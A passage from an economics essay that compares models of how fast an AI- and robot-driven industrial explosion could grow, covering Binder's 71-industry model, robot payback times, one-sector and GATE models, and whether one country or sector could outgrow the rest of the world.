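In the middle row, the second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third takes 1.5. The third is close to the 1.3 years a doubling would take at the economy's maximum growth rate, so by then the economy has nearly reached the turnpike. Paying for robots and computing instead of getting labour free delays the first doubling by only about 0.2 years. With round-the-clock operation, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

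Calculating with a single total gets the overall date nearly right. The formula for output parity in the last section gives 4.1 years at the same growth rate, with a seed investment of 13% and the lower capital-output ratio. But that formula doesn't show that power plants would delay the rest, or that machine makers would have to expand first.

The table assumes that the country keeps burning fossil fuels. Binder assesses the alternative to fossil fuels using each industry's payback time, the time its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting all indirect inputs. For electricity, this is about a month with the present mix of power plants but 1.6 years with ordinary solar panels. Growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so solar power alone limits it to 0.64 a year. Including the needs of other industries lowers the maximum to 0.48, compared with 1.15 for fossil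 fuels under the same assumptions. A changeover to solar would therefore probably take longer than the table shows. Lightweight panels designed to last only a year might generate the energy used to make them within weeks, but they would need types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

### Construction delays, saving and reuse

The figures so far assume that new capacity starts work immediately. The next table adds a delay between using the materials and getting the capacity, and it limits the share of output the economy can save and invest. All rows assume round-the-clock operation.

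| Most the economy saves | Delay | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | none | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 | over 10 |

A half-year delay corresponds roughly to plants that take a year to build. Builders use materials throughout the job, so the first deliveries arrive a year before the plant opens and the last arrive just before it does, which averages out to about half a year. Most factories today take one to two years to build, so the rows with a delay are more believable than those without.

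Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. With consumption fixed at today's level and no limit on saving, the economy invests over 60% of its output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. No real country would hold its consumption down for that long. But consumption also couldn't rise everywhere from the first day, because several industries now send their whole surplus to consumers and have nothing left to expand with. With no delays, utilities double in under six years even if the economy saves only 20% of its output.

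The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, so another version of the model lets the planner dismantle some of it and reuse the parts. This speeds up the doubling of utilities by a few months at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share. People are using most of the existing capital, and the part that fast growth doesn't need is mostly housing and similar property, which contains little that a factory can use. Putting off purchases of cars and other durable goods doesn't help much either, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

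That test measures the materials saved by reuse, but the bigger advantage may be the time saved, since in most Western countries converting a car plant is much quicker than building a new factory. Reuse could therefore matter more than the model estimates when construction delays are long.

### What fixed net exports leave out

With net exports held fixed, the United States keeps importing as much as it does now, but American plants make every extra machine, girder and transformer the changeover needs.

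An AI-directed sector in one country could get around this limit by importing machines. In the shoe example, if the works imported ten machines a year, as many as it makes for itself in the first year, the total number of machines would double after 2.6 years instead of 3.5, and later doublings would also come about a year sooner. The works' own output would soon far exceed the imports, and growth would settle at the same rate as without them. So imports help most at the beginning, when the economy has the wrong mix of industries. The country would have to pay for them by exporting more of something else or by borrowing.

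Imports would help most with machinery and metals, which already double fastest in the model. A country can buy machine tools, steel and solar panels abroad, but it has to do most construction at home and can't import much electricity. Most of the capital in utilities is in long-lived structures such as power plants and transmission lines, so importing turbines and transformers would probably do much less to shorten the wait for electricity.

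Scale also limits imports. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if other countries devote the same share of their economies to machinery, they make about three times as much of it as American firms do. Doubling the American supply with imports would take about a third of their machinery output, far above the 2.5% share at which the buyer of gears stopped being a price taker.

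The world's net exports are always zero, so holding them fixed introduces no error. In this respect the model describes a worldwide changeover better than an American one. But it uses American data, and the world invests a larger share of its output than the United States does, so it could probably change over faster. Binder gets comparable growth rates from the tables of other advanced economies but could not find reliable data for China. China's factories use more labour and less equipment, so Binder expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher.

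### Dearer goods first, cheaper goods later

The model tracks quantities, but people would experience the changeover partly through prices. In the early boom that Binder expects, investors would outbid other buyers for resources that would otherwise go into consumption or replacing worn-out equipment. Physical goods would become more expensive, and underused factories would produce more. Factory employment might rise while the boom lasted.

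In this account, unlike in the main version of the model, some consumers would respond to higher prices by going without, as buyers of cheap phones did during the memory shortage of 2026. Their cutbacks would free materials and workers for new factories. The first doubling could then come sooner than in the model, but living standards would fall for a while.

The extra hiring also helps explain the fastest results. Running equipment round the clock cuts the time to the first doubling of utilities from 4.3 years to 2.4. There would be hardly any robots at the start, so people would have to staff many of the extra shifts. Those jobs might disappear once there were enough robots.

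People might also keep some jobs that machines couldn't do. Binder argues that this would slow growth less than it seems, because workers from all the other jobs would be free to do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If that task takes years of training, or few people have the skill, a shortage of workers could limit growth much earlier.

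Once machines made most goods, those goods would become very cheap. Prices would rise first, because investors can place orders long before the new factories can fill them.

The turning point may come at different times for different goods. Machinery output may double within months, but machinery prices won't fall if orders grow even faster. Electricity could well stay expensive longest, because its supply grows most slowly and every other industry needs it.

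### Chips inside a broad industry

Some critics think leading-edge chips, rather than electricity, would determine the pace. A table of 71 industries groups these chips with phones and measuring instruments. It puts the equipment that makes them under machinery, along with tractors and air conditioners. When the planner expands machinery, the model treats all of it as one product, so it can't represent a shortage of chip-making tools.

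The most specialised of these tools use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at roughly $50 billion. The three and a half EUV tools needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of that. Doubling their price would hardly matter to anyone building a data centre, but without them no one could make leading-edge chips. Tables in dollars don't show that the tools have no substitute, because they record only what the tools cost.

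The model holds net exports fixed, which makes the omission worse. The United States buys its EUV tools from the Dutch company ASML, but in the model any extra tools would have to come from American machinery makers, none of which sells them.

Binder has replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that if chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can build more of them in advance. But Binder conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries. The critics doubt that extra money can speed up such a complicated supply chain, although the limit might appear only after several doublings.

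A lot depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central assumption is that one server with eight AI processors, drawing about 12 kilowatts, replaces 130 people. About 1.2 million servers, using about 15 gigawatts, could then do the work of all 160 million or so American workers. The worldwide AI investment of 2026, $1 trillion, would buy 24 gigawatts of AI campuses, so on this assumption chips are no obstacle at first. But the assumption rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If each job took a hundred times as much computing, replacing the same workforce would take 1,500 gigawatts, or over 60 years of building at the 2026 pace.

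*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* uses a separate delay for bringing finished chip plants into operation, and allows about 90 days for an advanced chip to pass through the factory at present. It assumes that AI systems would shorten most such waits and eliminate regulatory delays. The maximum growth rate is 0.68 a year when every industry has its own delay, close to the 0.63 from average delays. This is decent evidence that slow chip plants would not hold back an economy that already had enough of them, but much weaker evidence that an economy could get enough of them quickly, which is what the critics doubt.

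Older kinds of chip are a partial solution, because manufacturers can make them without EUV tools and could probably expand production faster. The resulting computers would be larger and use more electricity for the same work, which would add to the demand on a power supply that is already slow to grow.

### A planner is not a market

The imaginary planner knows every industry's needs years ahead and never builds the wrong plant, while real investors have to guess. Economic theory gives some reason to think markets would still head in the same direction. McKenzie (1995), in *The Competitive Equilibrium Turnpike II*, extends an earlier argument that competitive markets also follow a turnpike if people are patient enough, meaning that their discount factor (the weight they give the next period relative to this one) is close enough to 1.

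That result concerns the long run, but the changeover depends on the first few years. If investors in the shoe example misjudge demand and send half of all new machines to the shoe factories, the first two doublings each take nearly a year longer. The first takes 4.4 years instead of 3.5, and the second takes 2.4 instead of 1.5. Limits on saving account for people investing too little, but not for this mistake, because the planner still invests every saved dollar in the right place.

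Binder expects competition to keep investment high, since companies and countries that reinvested less would fall behind. Regulation could slow the process, but the factories could move to places that allowed them. However, Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026), thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right for the 71-industry model, which gives a good idea of how soon the changeover could happen if everyone worked towards it, but not of whether investors and governments would do so.

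### Production methods after 2017

The tables record how American firms produced things in 2017. The last section gave a range of 1 to 2 a year for the maximum growth rate if those methods change. Older methods can help because, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, the maximum growth rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of equipment used per unit of output.

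The third part also estimates that removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for human workers would by itself raise the maximum rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. In another calculation, producers of 97 comparable goods, such as electricity and aluminium, choose the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with better management and equipment designed for a shorter life, this gives a maximum rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. The upper figure depends partly on an AI model's engineering guesses about how much cheaper designers could make each type of machine.

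These growth rates apply to an economy that has already changed over to better methods. Those methods would speed up the first doubling less, because existing plants use the old methods and machine makers would have to retool before they could supply equipment for the new ones.

A change of methods also changes the best mix of industries, so the planner's target moves. The turnpike logic still holds. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved turnpike theorems for a growth model that changes over time, without requiring a best path with fixed proportions. But that model has no uncertainty. Real investors would not know which methods were coming, and if they expected a much better machine next year, some would put off buying this year's.

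## Checking what a growth model assumes about the outside economy

The 71-industry model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has no prices, so nobody ever outbids the planner for a machine tool, and a fixed figure for net exports stands in for the rest of the world. Anyone who models an industrial explosion has to make some choice of this kind, and many make it without comment. The choice can change the growth rate several-fold even when the robots are identical. Four questions help to find it:

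1. Is there an outside economy that sells to the sector, buys from it or invests in it?
2. Do prices move as the sector buys and sells more?
3. Does the model mark a changeover, a point at which the sector stops being small and different rules apply?
4. Does this treatment make growth look too fast or too slow, and at what stage?

A model that assumes the sector can always buy chips and rent factories at today's prices will be about right for the first few doublings, then increasingly overestimate growth. A model in which the sector builds everything itself from the start will underestimate growth at first but become more accurate as the sector grows. A growth rate taken from either model therefore applies to only one stage.

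### A robot that rents its factory

Davidson and Hadshar begin with a deliberately unrealistic case in which humanoid robots that can do any physical job appear tomorrow, at today's prices, with unlimited AI systems to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much by working day and night, and expert direction would double that again, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

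That price covers only something like rent on existing factories. If a factory costs $100 million and makes 1,000 robots a year for ten years, its cost adds $10,000 to the price of each robot.

Now suppose the sector has only this one factory and its output has to double every year. It makes 1,000 robots this year and must make 2,000 next year, so it needs a second factory by then. It has to produce $100 million worth of factory along with this year's robots, which comes to $100,000 per robot instead of $10,000.

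In general, growth multiplies the factory cost by the write-off period divided by the doubling time. The write-off period here is ten years, so doubling every two years would multiply the cost by five.

The effect on the robot depends on how much of its price pays for factories, and Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate this. If the share is h and the doubling time is T years, a robot earns its full cost when (in thousands of dollars):

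240T = 100(1 − h) + 100h × 10/T

| Share of today's robot price that pays for factories | Time for a robot to earn its cost if the sector builds its own factories |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| All of it | 24 months |

Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, which in this calculation means a share from 16% to 100%. Their second reason for this range is that builders usually take one to two years to finish a factory. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require new factories within weeks, about 50 times faster, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all.

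They then allow for cheaper labour. If half the cost of making a robot now pays for human thinking, such as design and management, and AI systems can do that work almost for free, the doubling time halves. That brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

The step from five months to one or two years comes when the sector goes from small to large. The robots and the technology stay the same. The only difference is that a small sector can use factories that other people have already built, while a large one needs more of them than exist. Davidson and Hadshar put the changeover at the point where the sector's demand for robots exceeds what the world's existing factories could make.

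The note doesn't say how many robots that is, but its figures allow a rough guess. If factories account for 20% of a robot's price, the capacity to build one robot a year requires about $200,000 of plant. American manufacturers use $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints this as billions, presumably by mistake). Converting a tenth of it would provide capacity for 2.7 million robots a year, between seven and eight doublings from the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. Much of the plant would be unsuitable, and rents would start to rise well before the sector had a tenth of it, so the true change would be more gradual than a single jump in cost.

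Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to a second method, which compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, and at that rate it would take about two years to match the value of its own capital. Running day and night should more than offset the cost of replacing human workers, and better management by AI might speed up production two- to fourfold. After also allowing for slow construction, they again estimate about a year or less.

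This method also relies on an outside economy, though less visibly. Manufacturers buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, and the $5.4 trillion doesn't include those industries' power stations, mines and railways. The calculation assumes that these suppliers will expand at today's prices whenever manufacturing does. A sector that also had to build its own power stations would double more slowly.

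The outside economy could grow a great deal before robots take over. Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers. They guess that better direction from AI could double what each worker produces, better-run firms could triple output, and office workers who switched to manual jobs could double it again. They round the total to tenfold. If suppliers of gears and steel also grew tenfold, the sector could go through about three more doublings before reaching the same share of their sales. Most models leave out this growth, so they may put the end of price-taking too early.

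### One-sector models

Many economists who model AI and growth treat the whole economy as a single sector. Their models have one kind of output, which people can consume or turn into more machines and AI workers at a fixed rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review this work in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and trace it to a 2001 model of Hanson's, in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines can do most jobs.

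Their own version has an equation for output and two for investment:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

growth of the workforce: dL/dt = sfY/c

growth of capital: dK/dt = s(1 − f)Y

L counts human and AI workers together, K is capital, and A is productivity. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of that on AI workers, which cost c dollars each. These equations leave out wear and tear, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as small compared with the growth rates that interest them. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000. Rearranging this gives the growth rate at any cost:

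g = 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

In the model, c is $15,000, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and an estimate of the brain's computing power. At that value, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows at 30% a year.

The model has no outside economy, which is correct for the world as a whole. But like Binder's two-part model, it has only one kind of output, so it leaves out the time that machinery and other capital-goods industries need to expand. As a result, the model's growth is too fast in the first years.

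The calculation also holds prices fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that it is static and ignores how demand would affect the price of computing. Under the formula, if demand doubled the cost of an AI worker to $30,000, growth would fall from 30% to 18% a year, and if the cost quadrupled, to 11%. Memory prices rose about fourfold in a year during the 2026 shortage, although memory is only part of the cost of an AI worker. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expected computing to become much cheaper over time, with hardware prices halving about every two and a half years.

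A one-sector model can also hide a fast-growing sector. If a sector with 1% of world output doubles in a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, world output grows by only about 4%, which would look like an ordinary good year. Because the model doesn't separate the sector from the outside economy, it can't show when the sector stops being small relative to that economy. Its growth rate is a world average and shouldn't be used as the growth rate of an AI-directed sector.

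### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is much more detailed, but it also treats the world as one economy. It starts with world output of a little over $100 trillion a year and about $450 trillion of capital. An imaginary planner divides the output among consumption, computing hardware, ordinary capital, and research on better hardware and software. More computing lets AI systems do a larger share of all tasks. Tasks that only people can do limit how much automating the others raises output, until no such tasks are left.

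The main advance over the earlier models is that fast expansion is expensive. Let x be the new computing hardware installed in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The average cost of each unit, relative to its basic price, is then:

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

Here a is the time, in years, over which the stock can expand without serious extra cost, and χ sets how steeply costs rise beyond that. By default, a is 2 and χ is 4. Epoch AI's researchers assume that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year, so a stock that doubles every year needs x to be about 1. The formula then gives a cost of ten times the basic price. (The match with the tenfold rise in Davidson and Hadshar's factory cost is a coincidence.) Under the gentler rule for ordinary capital, doubling the stock every year raises its average cost by less than 40%.

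These costs partly stand in for rising prices, but they depend on how fast the stock grows instead of how large the sector is. In the gear market described earlier, doubling purchases raised the price far more for a buyer with half of the market than for one with 1%. In *GATE*, doubling the stock every year costs ten times the basic price whether computing is a thousandth of the economy or half of it. This may be reasonable for AI chips, since AI companies already dominate that market. For a small sector buying steel, it would overstate the costs, and it would not raise them further when that sector became large.

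The size of the penalty is also very uncertain. The researchers allow a to range from 1 to 4 and χ from 3 to 5. Across those ranges, a stock that doubled every year would cost between 2.3 and 156 times the basic price. They base a mainly on 635 chip-plant projects from 1990 to 2020, which took about two years each. Their value for ordinary capital rests partly on British data from 1970 to 2000. Neither source includes an economy that doubled every year, so both estimates are long extrapolations.

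The paper's list of limitations answers most of the remaining questions. The model can't show prices, wages or interest rates. It doesn't separate manual tasks from mental ones, so AI systems can take over physical work such as bricklaying without robots. The researchers also say that the model's rising costs don't fully capture the limits on electricity supply and advanced chip manufacturing. These limitations probably make physical growth too fast. But the model also assumes that productivity outside AI never improves, which they think could make their estimates too conservative.

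The only changeover in GATE comes when AI can do every task, after which the planner can accumulate labour in the same way as machines. The model has no point at which the sector stops relying on outside suppliers, because the computing industry and its suppliers all draw on the same output. GATE is therefore a better guide to how much the world might invest in AI than to when an AI-directed sector could do without the outside economy.

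### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson, one of the two authors of the robot estimate, asked a similar question about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of world output. Davidson expects this to change once machines can replace workers, because extra output could buy extra labour, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. The illustrative equation is:

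Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output. The growth rate is kY, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. If every country grew in isolation, the largest would keep widening its lead.

But countries trade, and two countries that trade freely behave more like one large economy. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading with the other countries and they traded with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and grow three times as fast. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

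Davidson thinks that is within reach. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but if its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

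Starting with barely more than half of world output gives the leader little advantage, however. Under Davidson's equation, the gap between two economies' values of 1/Y never changes. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. When the leader has grown tenfold to 600, the rest has reached 100, and the leader has 86% of the total. It gets to 90% after growing 16-fold. A leader that started with 51% would have to grow nearly 200-fold to reach 90%. Davidson notes that growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology unless the leader took control of new resources, for example in space. A leader that started with barely more than half might reach those limits before it reached 90%.

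### What cutting off trade would cost

One objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson's example is chipmaking, which depends on steps that firms carry out in many countries. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

Davidson replies that this means a leader would lose output by separating, but could still do it. Suppose trade stops and every country's output falls to a third. A leader with 60 units drops to 20 and the rest drop from 40 to about 13, so the leader still has 60% of the total. The threefold loss is only an illustration, and it would be temporary. If output doubled every year, the leader would regain its original output in about 19 months. If it doubled every few weeks, recovery would take months at most.

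The leader might avoid even that loss. Since it could survive a break in trade, it could demand terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also separate gradually, replacing one import after another, so its output would grow more slowly for a while but never fall. Davidson considers gradual separation especially plausible.

The reply depends on everyone losing the same share of output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. If the leader's output falls to a third but the rest of the world, which has more kinds of suppliers, loses only 30%, the leader has 20 units against 28 and loses its majority. A leader that starts with 60% of world output keeps its majority only if the factor by which its output shrinks is less than 1.5 times the factor for everyone else. For a leader that starts with 70%, the limit is about 2.3 times. A sector that imports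 its most advanced chips could easily lose a larger share of its output than the chip sellers do.

Gradual separation is more convincing because the leader can keep importing each good until it has a working replacement. It also fits how an AI-directed sector would probably develop. But it takes time, and suppliers who saw what was happening might raise their prices or stop selling while the sector still needed their goods.

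### When the 50% threshold applies

The threshold of one half depends on everyone following the same law, in which growth depends only on size. Davidson describes a case where this isn't so in an appendix on whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI systems and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, so it starts with a quarter of 1% of the total. If its capital doubles every month for nine months, it reaches $512 trillion.

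Davidson doubted this would happen soon after AI systems could do all human work, because physical capital was estimated to double about once a year at that stage. At that speed, the company would need almost nine years to pass the rest of the world, even if the rest did not grow. In a later note, Davidson found it more plausible, because the relevant speed is the one reached after AI software has finished its own rapid improvement. However likely it is, the example shows that a lasting difference in growth rates can overcome almost any difference in size.

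Both cases fit one formula, in which an economy's growth rate is kY^p, where Y is its output and p measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If the sector would grow R times as fast as the outside economy at equal size, it grows faster whenever its output is more than R^(−1/p) times the outside economy's, and it continues to grow faster from then on.

Davidson and Hadshar used past falls in the cost of various products to estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. This suggests values of p from 1 for one doubling, as in the equation for countries, to 1/5 for five.

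| Sector's growth rate at equal size | Share needed if growth speeds up twofold with each doubling | With every three doublings | With every five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the outside economy's | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as fast | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| Four times as fast | 20% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If growth rates don't depend on size at all, the threshold disappears. A sector that grows faster than the rest will eventually overtake it, whatever its starting share, and economies that grow at the same rate keep their shares.

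The 50% figure is therefore best used only for rivals with similar technology, such as an American bloc and a Chinese one that both have advanced robots. It is of very little use for comparing an AI-directed sector with an outside economy that people run. At the growth rate of 0.6 a year used earlier, such a sector would, while still tiny, grow about 20 times as fast as the world economy does now. To stop being small, it would have to keep that advantage for long enough.

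The sector would lose the advantage if it could not replace every input it imports. As calculated earlier, it eventually stops compounding even if the imports it cannot replace are only 5% of the cost of a new plant. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, falling export prices lead to a similar result.

The leading country could also lose its advantage if others copied its methods, which is Davidson's greatest doubt about one country outgrowing the world. Followers can learn from a robot or a chip by taking it apart, and companies in the leading country would want to sell their technology abroad. Davidson thinks a government would need a large and well-coordinated effort to stop them.

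England's experience during the Industrial Revolution supports this doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that the country banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

Copying takes time, though, and a delay matters more when growth is fast. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one is a year behind. The leader always has two-thirds of their combined output if output doubles every year, and more than 99.9% if it doubles every month. Followers with good AI systems of their own could presumably copy faster than people have in the past.

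### Where the factories are

A country that leads in AI might contain little of the AI-directed sector. Davidson points out that most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and expects most manufacturing to stay outside even if American companies have far better AI. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

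Who gained from this would depend on competition between American AI companies. If there were only one, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit. If several competed, the German firms that owned the factories might keep most of it. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

Whether a growth model has an outside economy depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. A German factory that American AI systems run without human workers is inside the AI-directed sector but outside the American economy. The AI-directed sector could become larger than the human-run economy while the American share of world output hardly changed. A model that divides the world by country would not show this shift, even if it had happened in every country.

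The table applies the four questions to the main models described so far.

| Model | Outside economy? | Do prices move? | Changeover? | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventura's small trading region | Yes, at world prices | Only as world capital grows | Gradual, with the region's share of capital | Too fast if the region's products are distinctive |
| Acemoglu and Ventura | Yes | Yes, export prices fall | None, since every country stays small | Too slow for a sector that replaces its imports |
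| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, von Neumann growth rate | No | No | No | Too fast at first, too slow once methods improve |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two-part model | Yes, as an investor | No | Output parity | Too fast if any import is hard to replace |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 71 industries | Only as fixed net exports | No | Gradual shift towards machinery | Too slow for a country that can import machines, too fast if investors misjudge demand |
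| Denain and Rivière's robot study | Yes, as parts suppliers | No, it compares quantities | When robots need more parts than factories make | Too slow if AI speeds up factory building |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's self-copying factories | Only as investors | No | No | Too fast if factories still need imports |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot payback | Yes, as owners of factories | One step, from renting to building | Yes, but undated | Five months is too fast for a large sector, one to two years too slow for a small one |
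| Erdil and Besiroglu, one sector | No | No | No | Too fast at first |
| *GATE* | No | Costs rise with speed, not size | Only when AI can do every task | Too slow for a small sector, probably too fast for physical industry later |
| Davidson, rival countries | Yes, as a rival bloc | No | At half of world output | Threshold too high if one side has a lasting advantage |
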